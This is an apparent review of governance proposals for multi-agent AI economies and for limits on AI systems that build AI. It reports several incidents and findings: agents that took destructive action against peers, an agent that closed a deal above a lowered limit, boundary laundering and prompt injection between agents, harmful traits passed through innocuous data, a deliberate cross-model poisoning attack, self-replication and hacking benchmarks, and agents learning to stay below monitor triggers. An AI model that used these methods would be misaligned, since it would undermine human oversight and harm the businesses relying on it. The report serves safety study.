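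Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. A company therefore can't assume that good behaviour in a developer's tests will continue among agents the developer never tested.

### When an agent cannot tell who is speaking

Critics of this approach can point out that a model receives only text, and anyone can write "the manager has approved this". Even a sub-agent that perfectly follows the rule about principals is vulnerable to the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated, because the rule requires it to obey its orchestrator.

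The usual reply is that software outside the model should establish who sent a message. Microsoft says in *Responsible AI in 2026* that its work increasingly focuses on controls such as agent identities, tool permissions and monitoring. The model then only has to treat each message according to its verified label. But the label only identifies the sender, and a genuine orchestrator can still pass on text written by a supplier.

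An agent can also judge a request by the harm it could do. Anthropic wants Claude to give an operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases, and to refuse some requests no matter who makes them. A payment agent, for example, could treat every change to a supplier's bank details as suspect, whoever asked for it. An agent can usually accept unverified requests to be more cautious safely, although a competitor could exploit this by sending false warnings that halt the company's purchasing.

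### What distrust costs

Agents that distrust each other also get less done. Suppose a job involves 20 handoffs, and at each one the receiving agent has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing. The chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If each refusal goes to a person, about a third of all jobs will wait for human review, which the agents were meant to reduce.

Developers recognise that too much distrust can make agents less helpful. Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe, and OpenAI says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. An agent could distrust only requests that need authority. For example, a search agent can share a price with any agent that needs it for the job, but a payment agent should check that a request is authorised before it moves money.

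Too much distrust could also make agents ignore good advice. Some agents in the July incident read the message board and refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). An agent trained to disregard its peers would have ignored that objection too.

A few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Developers would probably not want to train agents to do this, because an agent might be wrong about which of its peers was misbehaving. Openly refusing is safer, but it would not have stopped the transfer unless a person or a monitor saw the refusal in time.

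## Rules and shared institutions for whole populations of agents

An agent that refuses to do something harmful can lose out to agents that go ahead. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate this with a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten keep going and return with a catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Human captains at least risk fines and damaged reputations. Bariach and Law argue that agents will soon face similar choices without comparable deterrents.

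Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose behaviour would stay unpredictable even if each agent were made safe. Well-behaved agents may still behave badly as a group, and any open environment will contain agents with different values, or with none. Bariach and Law still want developers to train safe agents, but they think the rules and incentives of the agents' shared environment deserve equally serious investment.

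*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures by the agents' incentives. The report comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two of a company's agents each order the same 200 chairs. Conflict happens when agents' goals clash. Collusion happens when agents cooperate at someone else's expense, as when sellers' agents keep prices high. All three can happen while every agent does roughly what its owner asked.

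### General ability from narrower agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability alone. They call this patchwork AGI. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will first appear as a single model that its developer can test before release.

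One example is a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and an orchestrator combines the results. Together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone, and a network with enough different skills might be able to do almost anything.

Economic incentives could push agents in this direction without anyone planning it. The strongest model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised ones. Protocols such as MCP and A2A let these agents find and use each other's skills. A better orchestrator could suddenly make the whole network more capable, and agents that can hire each other directly might not need an orchestrator. Agents in the network could also set the goals and hire people for narrow or physical jobs.

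People might not notice this, because a developer testing its own model would find nothing unusual. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information.

The hypothesis depends on specialised agents keeping some advantage over general ones, which has become less certain. The paper noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but Reid and colleagues describe rapid improvement in single agents since late 2024, especially in software. If this continues, one model may become general before any network does. The network is also still sparse, because few companies outside coding deliberately connect their agents. Tomašev and colleagues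 reply that their safeguards would be useful in either case, because several general agents that trade with each other would also need rules.

### Four layers of defence

No single safeguard is likely to be enough, so the paper proposes four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules under which agents deal with each other | Identities, reputation, fees, circuit breakers |
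| Baseline agent safety | Set requirements that each agent must meet to enter | Resistance to attacks, reliable shutdown, a sandbox for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect failures that nobody expected | Tracking of interactions, trained human overseers, test attacks |
| Regulation | Apply authority from outside the market | Standards, liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

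To enter the market, an agent would need a certificate showing that it resists attacks, and it would have to requalify as the tests improved. Overseers would have to be able to stop both the agent and any work it had passed to others. Each agent would also register a role, such as "data analyst", which would determine the tools and data it could use.

These requirements create the same problem as with the fishing boats. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may be slower and more expensive than a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues want certified agents to be able to charge more, but acknowledge that it isn't always possible to estimate a complex task's risks in advance. A buyer who can't tell how much risk a certificate removes may not pay extra for it.

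The market would also have controls against a sudden increase in the group's abilities. Agents that run code could contact agents that hold data only through a slow, monitored gateway. If a group began creating new agents very quickly or taking over computing resources, the market would quarantine it and limit its resources. In an emergency, overseers could disable tools that let agents modify themselves.

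Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can observe and slow down transactions more easily than they can understand a model's internal reasoning. This advantage would shrink if agents stopped communicating in readable language. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody is responsible for preventing that on the open internet.

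According to the paper, the layers protect well only if their failures are mostly independent. Such independence seems unlikely because reputation, deposits and liability all need reliable identities, so an attacker who can create false identities weakens all three at once.

### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, describes the kind of market these layers would protect. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other. Someone may design such an economy, or it may grow by accident. The more permeable its boundary, the more it and the human economy can affect each other.

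If the boundary were completely sealed, a crash inside would hurt nobody, but the company would never get its chairs. Any connection that makes the agents' work valuable could also let harm out, a tension that *Distributional AGI Safety* calls the leakage problem.

A financial crash in a permeable agent market could spread to the wider economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading contributed, US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value. Fraud would spread too, since an agent that cheats another in such a market takes a real person's money. Inequality would also spread, because more capable agents negotiate better deals and their owners could spend the gains on even more capable agents. Harm can also enter the market from outside, for example through prompt injection.

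A designed boundary would let agents receive outside data only through approved connections, and people would check the agents' payments, code and messages before they took effect outside. But there could be far too many outputs for people to check, and a very capable group of agents might manipulate the reviewers.

*Virtual Agent Economies* also suggests having agents trade in their own currency of credits. If people could exchange credits for dollars only under supervision, a crash in the credits' value would not immediately reduce anyone's bank balance. Some exchange would still be necessary, and a panic would probably spread through it. The paper also considers giving every user the same number of credits so that richer users' agents could not outbid everyone else for shared resources, though a more capable agent might still bid more skilfully.

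No single company can decide how permeable the agent economy is, because agents can trade elsewhere if one marketplace tightens its boundary. Without coordinated action, according to the paper, a vast and highly permeable economy is likely to emerge by accident.

### Buying chairs from a stranger

Suppose the company's negotiating agent finds a seller it has never dealt with. The seller's agent offers 200 chairs at $38 each, or $7,600 in total, and wants a $1,000 deposit. In a marketplace with most of the proposed institutions, the purchase might go like this:

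1. The marketplace checks the seller's agent's identifier, its legal owner and its safety certificate before letting it trade.
2. The negotiating agent looks up the seller's record of past sales.
3. The seller puts up a bond, which a third party holds and the seller loses if it cheats.
4. Both agents state the terms in a fixed format, so that "delivery" means the same thing to each.
5. The purchasing manager approves the order, and the deposit clears after a day, during which the manager can still cancel.
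6. The marketplace records the sale and looks for suspicious patterns across many sales.

Reid and colleagues give an example of why the delay in step 5 matters. A company mistakenly lets an agent spend $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

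The company could also hold back the remaining $6,600 in a smart contract, a program that pays automatically when its conditions are met. Such a program can't assess the quality of complicated work, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that an AI judge decide whether the seller has met the terms. They want independent bodies to provide these judges and test them strictly, because a seller might try to manipulate the judge.

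### No trusted issuer of identities

In step 1, the seller's agent proves its identity by signing messages with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a registry lists along with the agent's owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates several possible functions of such a system: linking an agent to a real person or company, certifying claims about the agent (such as which tools it can use), and identifying one particular instance. *Distributional AGI Safety* would also link agents created by other agents to an owner.

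*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) proposes unique identifiers, registries and central incident reporting for agents. The aim is to make agents as visible as ships, whose positions, owners and past routes are tracked. Agents will be harder to track than ships, because anyone can copy an agent in seconds and run it in another country.

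A signature shows only that the sender has a certain key, so the company also needs someone it trusts to verify who owns that key. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for this are mature, but no widely trusted issuer exists. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to other people's agents, and people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer.

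Websites once had a similar problem, because many lacked the certificate that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right address. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate authority, helped make secure connections nearly universal. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise an equivalent for agents, but none has taken on the job. It would also be harder than running Let's Encrypt, which only has to check that an applicant controls a web address. Software can do that in seconds, but checking which company is legally responsible for an agent takes more evidence and probably some human work.

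An issuer that discovers a fraud would also have trouble revoking the seller's credential, as companies do when they delegate across organisations. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage, but an agent that runs for months has to keep renewing them.

Identity checks can reveal more than a company wants. Zero-knowledge proofs would help, because they are a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. For example, a negotiating agent could prove that it can pay $7,600 without revealing that its limit is $9,000.

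### Reputation and bonds

The sales record in step 2 could consist of signed statements. A marketplace signs a statement that the seller has completed 300 orders, the seller keeps it, and later buyers check the signature. The statement is useful only to buyers who trust that marketplace.

A seller with a bad reputation can start again under a new identity if identities are easy to create. It can also create many identities that praise each other, which is called a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Owning many agents isn't fraud, but a rating system that treated each one as an independent reviewer would be easy to fool.

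One remedy is to link each agent to its owner and count each owner's opinion once. Another is proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. Worldcoin does this by scanning people's irises, while BrightID relies on verified users to vouch for others. Neither method would stop someone from paying strangers to lend their identities.

A seller may earn a genuine reputation for honesty on small orders and then use it to cheat on a large one. Language models also tend to give praise too much weight when they combine reports about a seller, so Reid and colleagues want platforms to reward users for reporting bad experiences. In August 2026, they found no working reputation system that both resisted fake identities and corrected for excessive praise. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry with reputation scores from many operators, but the scores depend on what agents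 report about each other.

The bond in step 3 gives buyers some protection even against a seller with no history. Suppose a dishonest seller would gain G by cheating, loses a bond of B if caught, and gets caught with probability d. If it keeps the gain either way, cheating doesn't pay when:

dB > G

If the seller could run off with the $1,000 deposit and the marketplace catches half of all cheats, the bond has to be more than $2,000. If it catches only one in ten, the bond has to be more than $10,000, which is more than the chairs cost. Bonds that large would keep out small honest sellers, and a wrong verdict could ruin them.

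*Institutional AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to rules in general, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. In this approach, a norm states what someone should do, and a rule adds a penalty for not doing it. The paper proposes a "governance graph", which lists the states an agent can be in, the signals that reveal a violation and the sanctions that follow. For example, two confirmed complaints might move a seller from "trusted" to "suspended". Designers would check that each penalty exceeds what an agent could gain by breaking the rule. The penalties work on any kind of agent because they don't depend on how it reasons, but the marketplace still has to detect violations.

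### Fees and speed limits

Making another offer costs an agent almost nothing, so a hostile buyer could send thousands to wear down a seller's agent or find its weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction, modelled on those economists have proposed for financial trading. At a tenth of a cent per message, a 40-message negotiation would cost four cents, and a flood of a million messages would cost $1,000. A rich attacker could still pay, and the tax would also fall on useful conversations.

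The same idea could protect shared databases. If agents fill one with repeated material, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. The paper proposes a high fee for adding an entry that is 95% the same as existing ones and a low fee for adding new information that others can verify. It notes that repetition is sometimes useful, so each database would need its own measure of value.

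A rate limit caps how often an agent can act, however much money it has. But if the limit applies to each identity, an agent with 100 identities can act 100 times as often.

### Watching the network

A marketplace can map its agents as a network, linking any two that trade, exchange messages or delegate work. Monitoring software can then look for circular sales that inflate a reputation, supposedly independent sellers whose prices move together, or an emerging intelligence core.

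Some problems arise only in populations of agents. For example, sellers' agents can fix prices without ever exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace look for matching price rises and suspend the agents involved. However, prices also rise together when timber or steel becomes more expensive, so automatic suspensions would punish some honest sellers.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three stages of oversight because trades happen too fast for people to review. AI overseers enforce simple rules and flag anything unusual, a second automated system can freeze an account while it gathers evidence, and people decide the new or most serious cases. All three stages rely on records that nobody can alter.

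Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to learn where the limits are and stay just below them, so they would keep the triggers secret and change them often, as financial auditors do. But if the triggers are secret, honest traders won't know why the marketplace suspended them, and outsiders will find it harder to check whether the overseers are fair.

Agents also copy themselves, disappear and act through other agents, so one trader may look like many. Each marketplace has data only on its own trades, and methods for combining partial data from many companies are at an early stage. On the open internet, agents interact with no operator between them.

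### Circuit breakers

Suppose a chair seller cuts its price and thousands of buying agents switch to it within seconds. The seller can't meet the demand, so it raises its price, and the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which does the same. Each agent is sensibly looking for the best deal, but together they make prices swing wildly. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction, which give sellers and regulators time to respond.

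A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a set limit is passed. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, possible triggers include a jump in the number of transactions, one group taking over resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response depends on how serious the problem is:

1. The marketplace raises fees or lowers rate limits for the agents or the part of the market involved.
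2. If that fails, it pauses all activity that isn't essential.
3. Overseers find out what happened and contain it if necessary.
4. Trading resumes.

This could work well inside one marketplace. But when one marketplace halts, agents can continue on others, where a faulty tool or false price may already have spread. According to Reid and colleagues, no operator can stop such a cascade alone. Other fields have the parts of a solution, such as trading halts on stock exchanges, the removal of bad software from registries, and emergency teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. But the companies that run agent platforms have no forum for acting together. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted trading across several platforms and other businesses lost money.

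A body that could identify every agent and halt every platform would solve much of this, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company, a government or even a group of agents might capture it and then switch off the safeguards or use them against others. Spreading control among several independent bodies reduces this risk but makes it harder to stop everything quickly. Tomašev and colleagues call for ways to keep the overseers accountable but don't work them out.

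### Five areas for action

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo based on a workshop that it had held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The workshop brought together 40 experts in policy, law, ethics and technical research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* sets out five areas for action, which could apply to the chair purchase like this:

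| Area | Proposal | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs, model registries and ways to trace responsibility | The company can find out who owns the seller's agent |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems, including for conflict, collusion and manipulation | The marketplace tests sellers' agents together before they trade |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Software freezes a suspicious account within seconds |
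| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | The company warns other buyers about a false seller |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and purchasing standards | The company buys only from sellers with certified agents |

The second area is difficult because the company can't examine a stranger's agent. It can test its own agent against imitation sellers, but the results depend on how well it guesses what real sellers will do. Reid and colleagues would prefer a shared test environment in which companies enter their own agents, and several projects are developing one.

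The memo does not settle who should carry out these actions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's online seminar *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), held a week later, raised the question of which organisations were best placed to carry out each one.

Another workshop, which the Center for AI Safety hosted in August with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, produced an overlapping list. The proposals described in the newsletter AI Frontiers include agent IDs and registration, "model deployment cards" that would report how agents behave after release, and limits on what agents can do in the financial system, to keep a rogue agent from amassing a large amount of money.

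### Which institutions exist

Most of these institutions exist only in part, or only in human markets.

| Institution | What exists | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Technical standards, and payment services that show merchants when an agent is buying | A widely trusted public issuer |
| Reputation | Early registries | A system that resists fake identities |
| Bonds and smart contracts | The basic software | Reliable AI judges for complex work |
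| Fees on interactions | Proposals borrowed from financial markets | A tested fee for agents |
| Network monitoring | Methods for finding fake accounts and price-fixing in human markets | Monitoring across platforms |
| Circuit breakers | Trading halts on stock exchanges, and limits on a company's own agents | A halt across agent platforms |
| Sandbox economies | Small studies of auctions between pairs of agents | A working economy with a controlled boundary |

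Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed. *Distributional AGI Safety* reports no experiment on the four layers together, so its case rests on argument and on experience with human markets. That experience is most useful for circuit breakers and fraud detection, which address problems that agents share with people. It is less useful for reputation systems, because an agent can quickly become many traders and a person can't.

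Reid and colleagues argue for building the shared parts soon, because they will be difficult or impossible to add once many agents depend on systems without them. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with small, supervised trials, such as using agents to manage energy on a university campus or share out water in one farming district. A campus trial could show whether fees and circuit breakers keep agents stable. It would be a weak test of identity and reputation systems, because the university would already know who owned every agent.

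## Limits on AI systems that build AI systems

Marketplace rules and payment gateways govern agents that already exist. Other proposals apply earlier, when one AI system builds or improves another. Their supporters want a person to approve some of this work, and want developers or governments to forbid other kinds.

They worry more about AI systems that copy themselves to new computers or help train more capable models than about an orchestrator that starts three sub-agents to buy chairs, because caps on sub-agents can deal with the latter. One reason for the greater worry is that training can pass a model's flaws to its successor, and so to every agent built on that successor.

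The other reason for limits is that AI that does research could shorten the time between models until people can't test each one properly, which takes weeks or months. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

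The extreme case is usually called recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, but its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Progress in AI has sped up by much less, because research needs more than code.

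### From the Beijing statement to minimum safeguards

In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They proposed several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule would cover both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

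The statement did not explain what counts as approval. An engineer who accepts an agent's change to training software has approved it, but may have little idea how it will affect the finished model. If this kind of approval is enough, a laboratory could automate nearly all its research without crossing the line. But the laboratories crossed it some time ago if approval requires people to understand every change.

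Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI R&D*. They propose four safeguards for developers whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

- The developer's staff understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, even when AI does the work.
- Software detects agents that seriously misuse the company's computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
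- The developer quickly tells its government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research, a duty that overlaps with some state incident-reporting laws.
- Security is strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical AI software, if rapid improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

These safeguards are easier to apply than the red line because they concern how a laboratory operates and don't require a ruling on each improvement. They also permit much more, since a developer could meet all four and still let AI do most of the research. The first will probably be the hardest to maintain because staff have less time to understand each change as changes come faster. Anthropic has told investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work.

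### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

To understand how a model was trained, staff need to know what was in its training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that reading the data may not be enough. The main experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and a program threw out any answer that contained anything else.
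3. They trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, using many different wordings.

The student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Numbers from a teacher with no instruction about owls did not have this effect.

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a harmful trait instead of a love of owls, using a teacher that had learned bad behaviour from examples of insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

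The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues give a proof that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's extra training shifts its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the weights changes the model's output on the number lists. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student learns to copy the teacher by reducing the squared difference between their outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own shift is:

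Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so copying the teacher on any subject tends to move the student in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. If the student starts from different weights, the same shift no longer has the same effect, and the argument fails. The proof also covers only one small training step, while real training takes many.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect to a small number of tokens that a teacher with different preferences would have written differently. Paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, designed a deliberate attack based on the same idea that worked across different models, even after another model had paraphrased every example in the dataset. Paraphrasing and switching base models therefore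 seem to protect better against accidental transfer than against deliberate attacks.

A developer that trains models on AI-written data should record where the data came from, even if the data look harmless. The record for each batch would name the model that wrote it, that model's base, and any instructions or extra training the model had at the time. If the developer later finds a hidden flaw in one model, it can trace every model trained on that model's data. These records matter most for successive versions built on the same base, because flaws can transfer accidentally between models that share a base. The records help only after someone notices the original flaw.

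### Tests of self-replication

The Beijing statement also covered self-copying. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that agents running two open models made working copies of themselves, in 50% of trials with one model and 90% with the other. The models' files were already on the machine, so the test left out much of what a copy would need to survive elsewhere.

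*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, divided self-replication into parts. An agent would have to get money and computing power, obtain a model's weights, install a copy on a new computer and keep it running. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a success rate above 50% in 15 families, and in nine when the researchers counted only the hardest version of each task.

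Those rates count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts. An agent with a 7% chance on each attempt would pass about half the time, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

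The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to about 60%, though the institute considered success unlikely under real conditions. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and installed a working copy of an open model, which could then attack the next machine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts, though it copied the weights of the open model Qwen rather than its own.

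In all these tests, the researchers gave the agents the goal or the means, so the results show what agents can do, not how often they would try it unprompted. Palisade's agents also faced no defenders. Stealing a closed model's weights from its developer would be a much harder first step than copying a file that anyone can download.

### When automated research triggers a safeguard

Developers have written thresholds for automated AI research into their safety policies. The table describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The description of Anthropic's policy follows the November summary in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

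| Threshold | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI plays a substantial part in doubling the pace of progress | The company records critical development work, uses AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside it, tests alignment systematically and reports on risks |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
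| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher exists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Development halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, "acceleration" | AI has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
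| Google DeepMind, "automation" | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with still stronger security |

Only OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a halt, and it is much higher than the others. A company whose progress had doubled in speed would meet Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's requires a fivefold increase.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework says that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards. This rule helps less with automated research, because a model can do research inside the company without being released to customers, and the framework covers internal use in only some cases.

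Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the policy lets Anthropic act on expected acceleration. Waiting for proof could mean acting too late, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished.

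According to Zinner, Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, but METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

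METR estimated that by October Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, since 2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.7. They also report that METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could be well below its threshold or well above it.

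Outsiders can't easily narrow it down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removal means that a threshold meant to reassure the public depends largely on private data.

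### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's recent statements differ on whether it has reached its acceleration threshold. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

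Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Part of the difference may be timing, since the company released several more models between the two statements. The two accounts may also differ in what they count as "recursive self-improvement". If the term includes any help that AI gives in building the next model, that help could matter a great deal to each release while overall progress stayed on its old trend, because other sources of progress had become harder to find. The October account is better evidence for the period it covers, since it included measurements and the interview did not. But if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI has recently sped up progress,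 he was describing something very close to the threshold's trigger, and an updated figure for the index would help settle the question.

### A 14-day wait

Anthropic went beyond its threshold's requirements on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called this an experiment and that the wait may grow longer. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to authorize a qualified agency to lengthen that period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between Anthropic's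 14 days and the proposed 60-day minimum to the competition Anthropic faces.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a laboratory's current model makes research twice as fast as people working alone, and a new one would make it 2.2 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, the laboratory uses the old model to do work that would take people 28 days alone. With the new model, it could have done the same work in 12.7 days, so the wait delays research by only 1.3 days. If the new model made research four times as fast instead of 2.2 times, the delay would be seven days. The limit therefore delays research most when a model brings a sudden jump, which is also when people most need time to test it.

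A rule that delays a model's internal deployment until it has had a set number of days of safety testing needs to define precisely which models have to wait. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the rule by making many small improvements. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each new model with the last one that finished its wait, so that small improvements add up. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could use those weights only for safety testing until the wait ended. It could keep training the model during that time. Blocking training too would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and would let untried research ideas pile up and take effect all at once when training resumed.

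Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had caused the delay.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put numbers on both measures in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. One of its milestones is AI that fully automates AI research, and the other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These are its median estimates:

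| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the same model. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during those weeks, so they begin training with better methods than they would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the postponement.

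Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but they object that his proposal would gain far less time than that. Their result is similar to Lifland's partly because they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so it does little to confirm Lifland's result.

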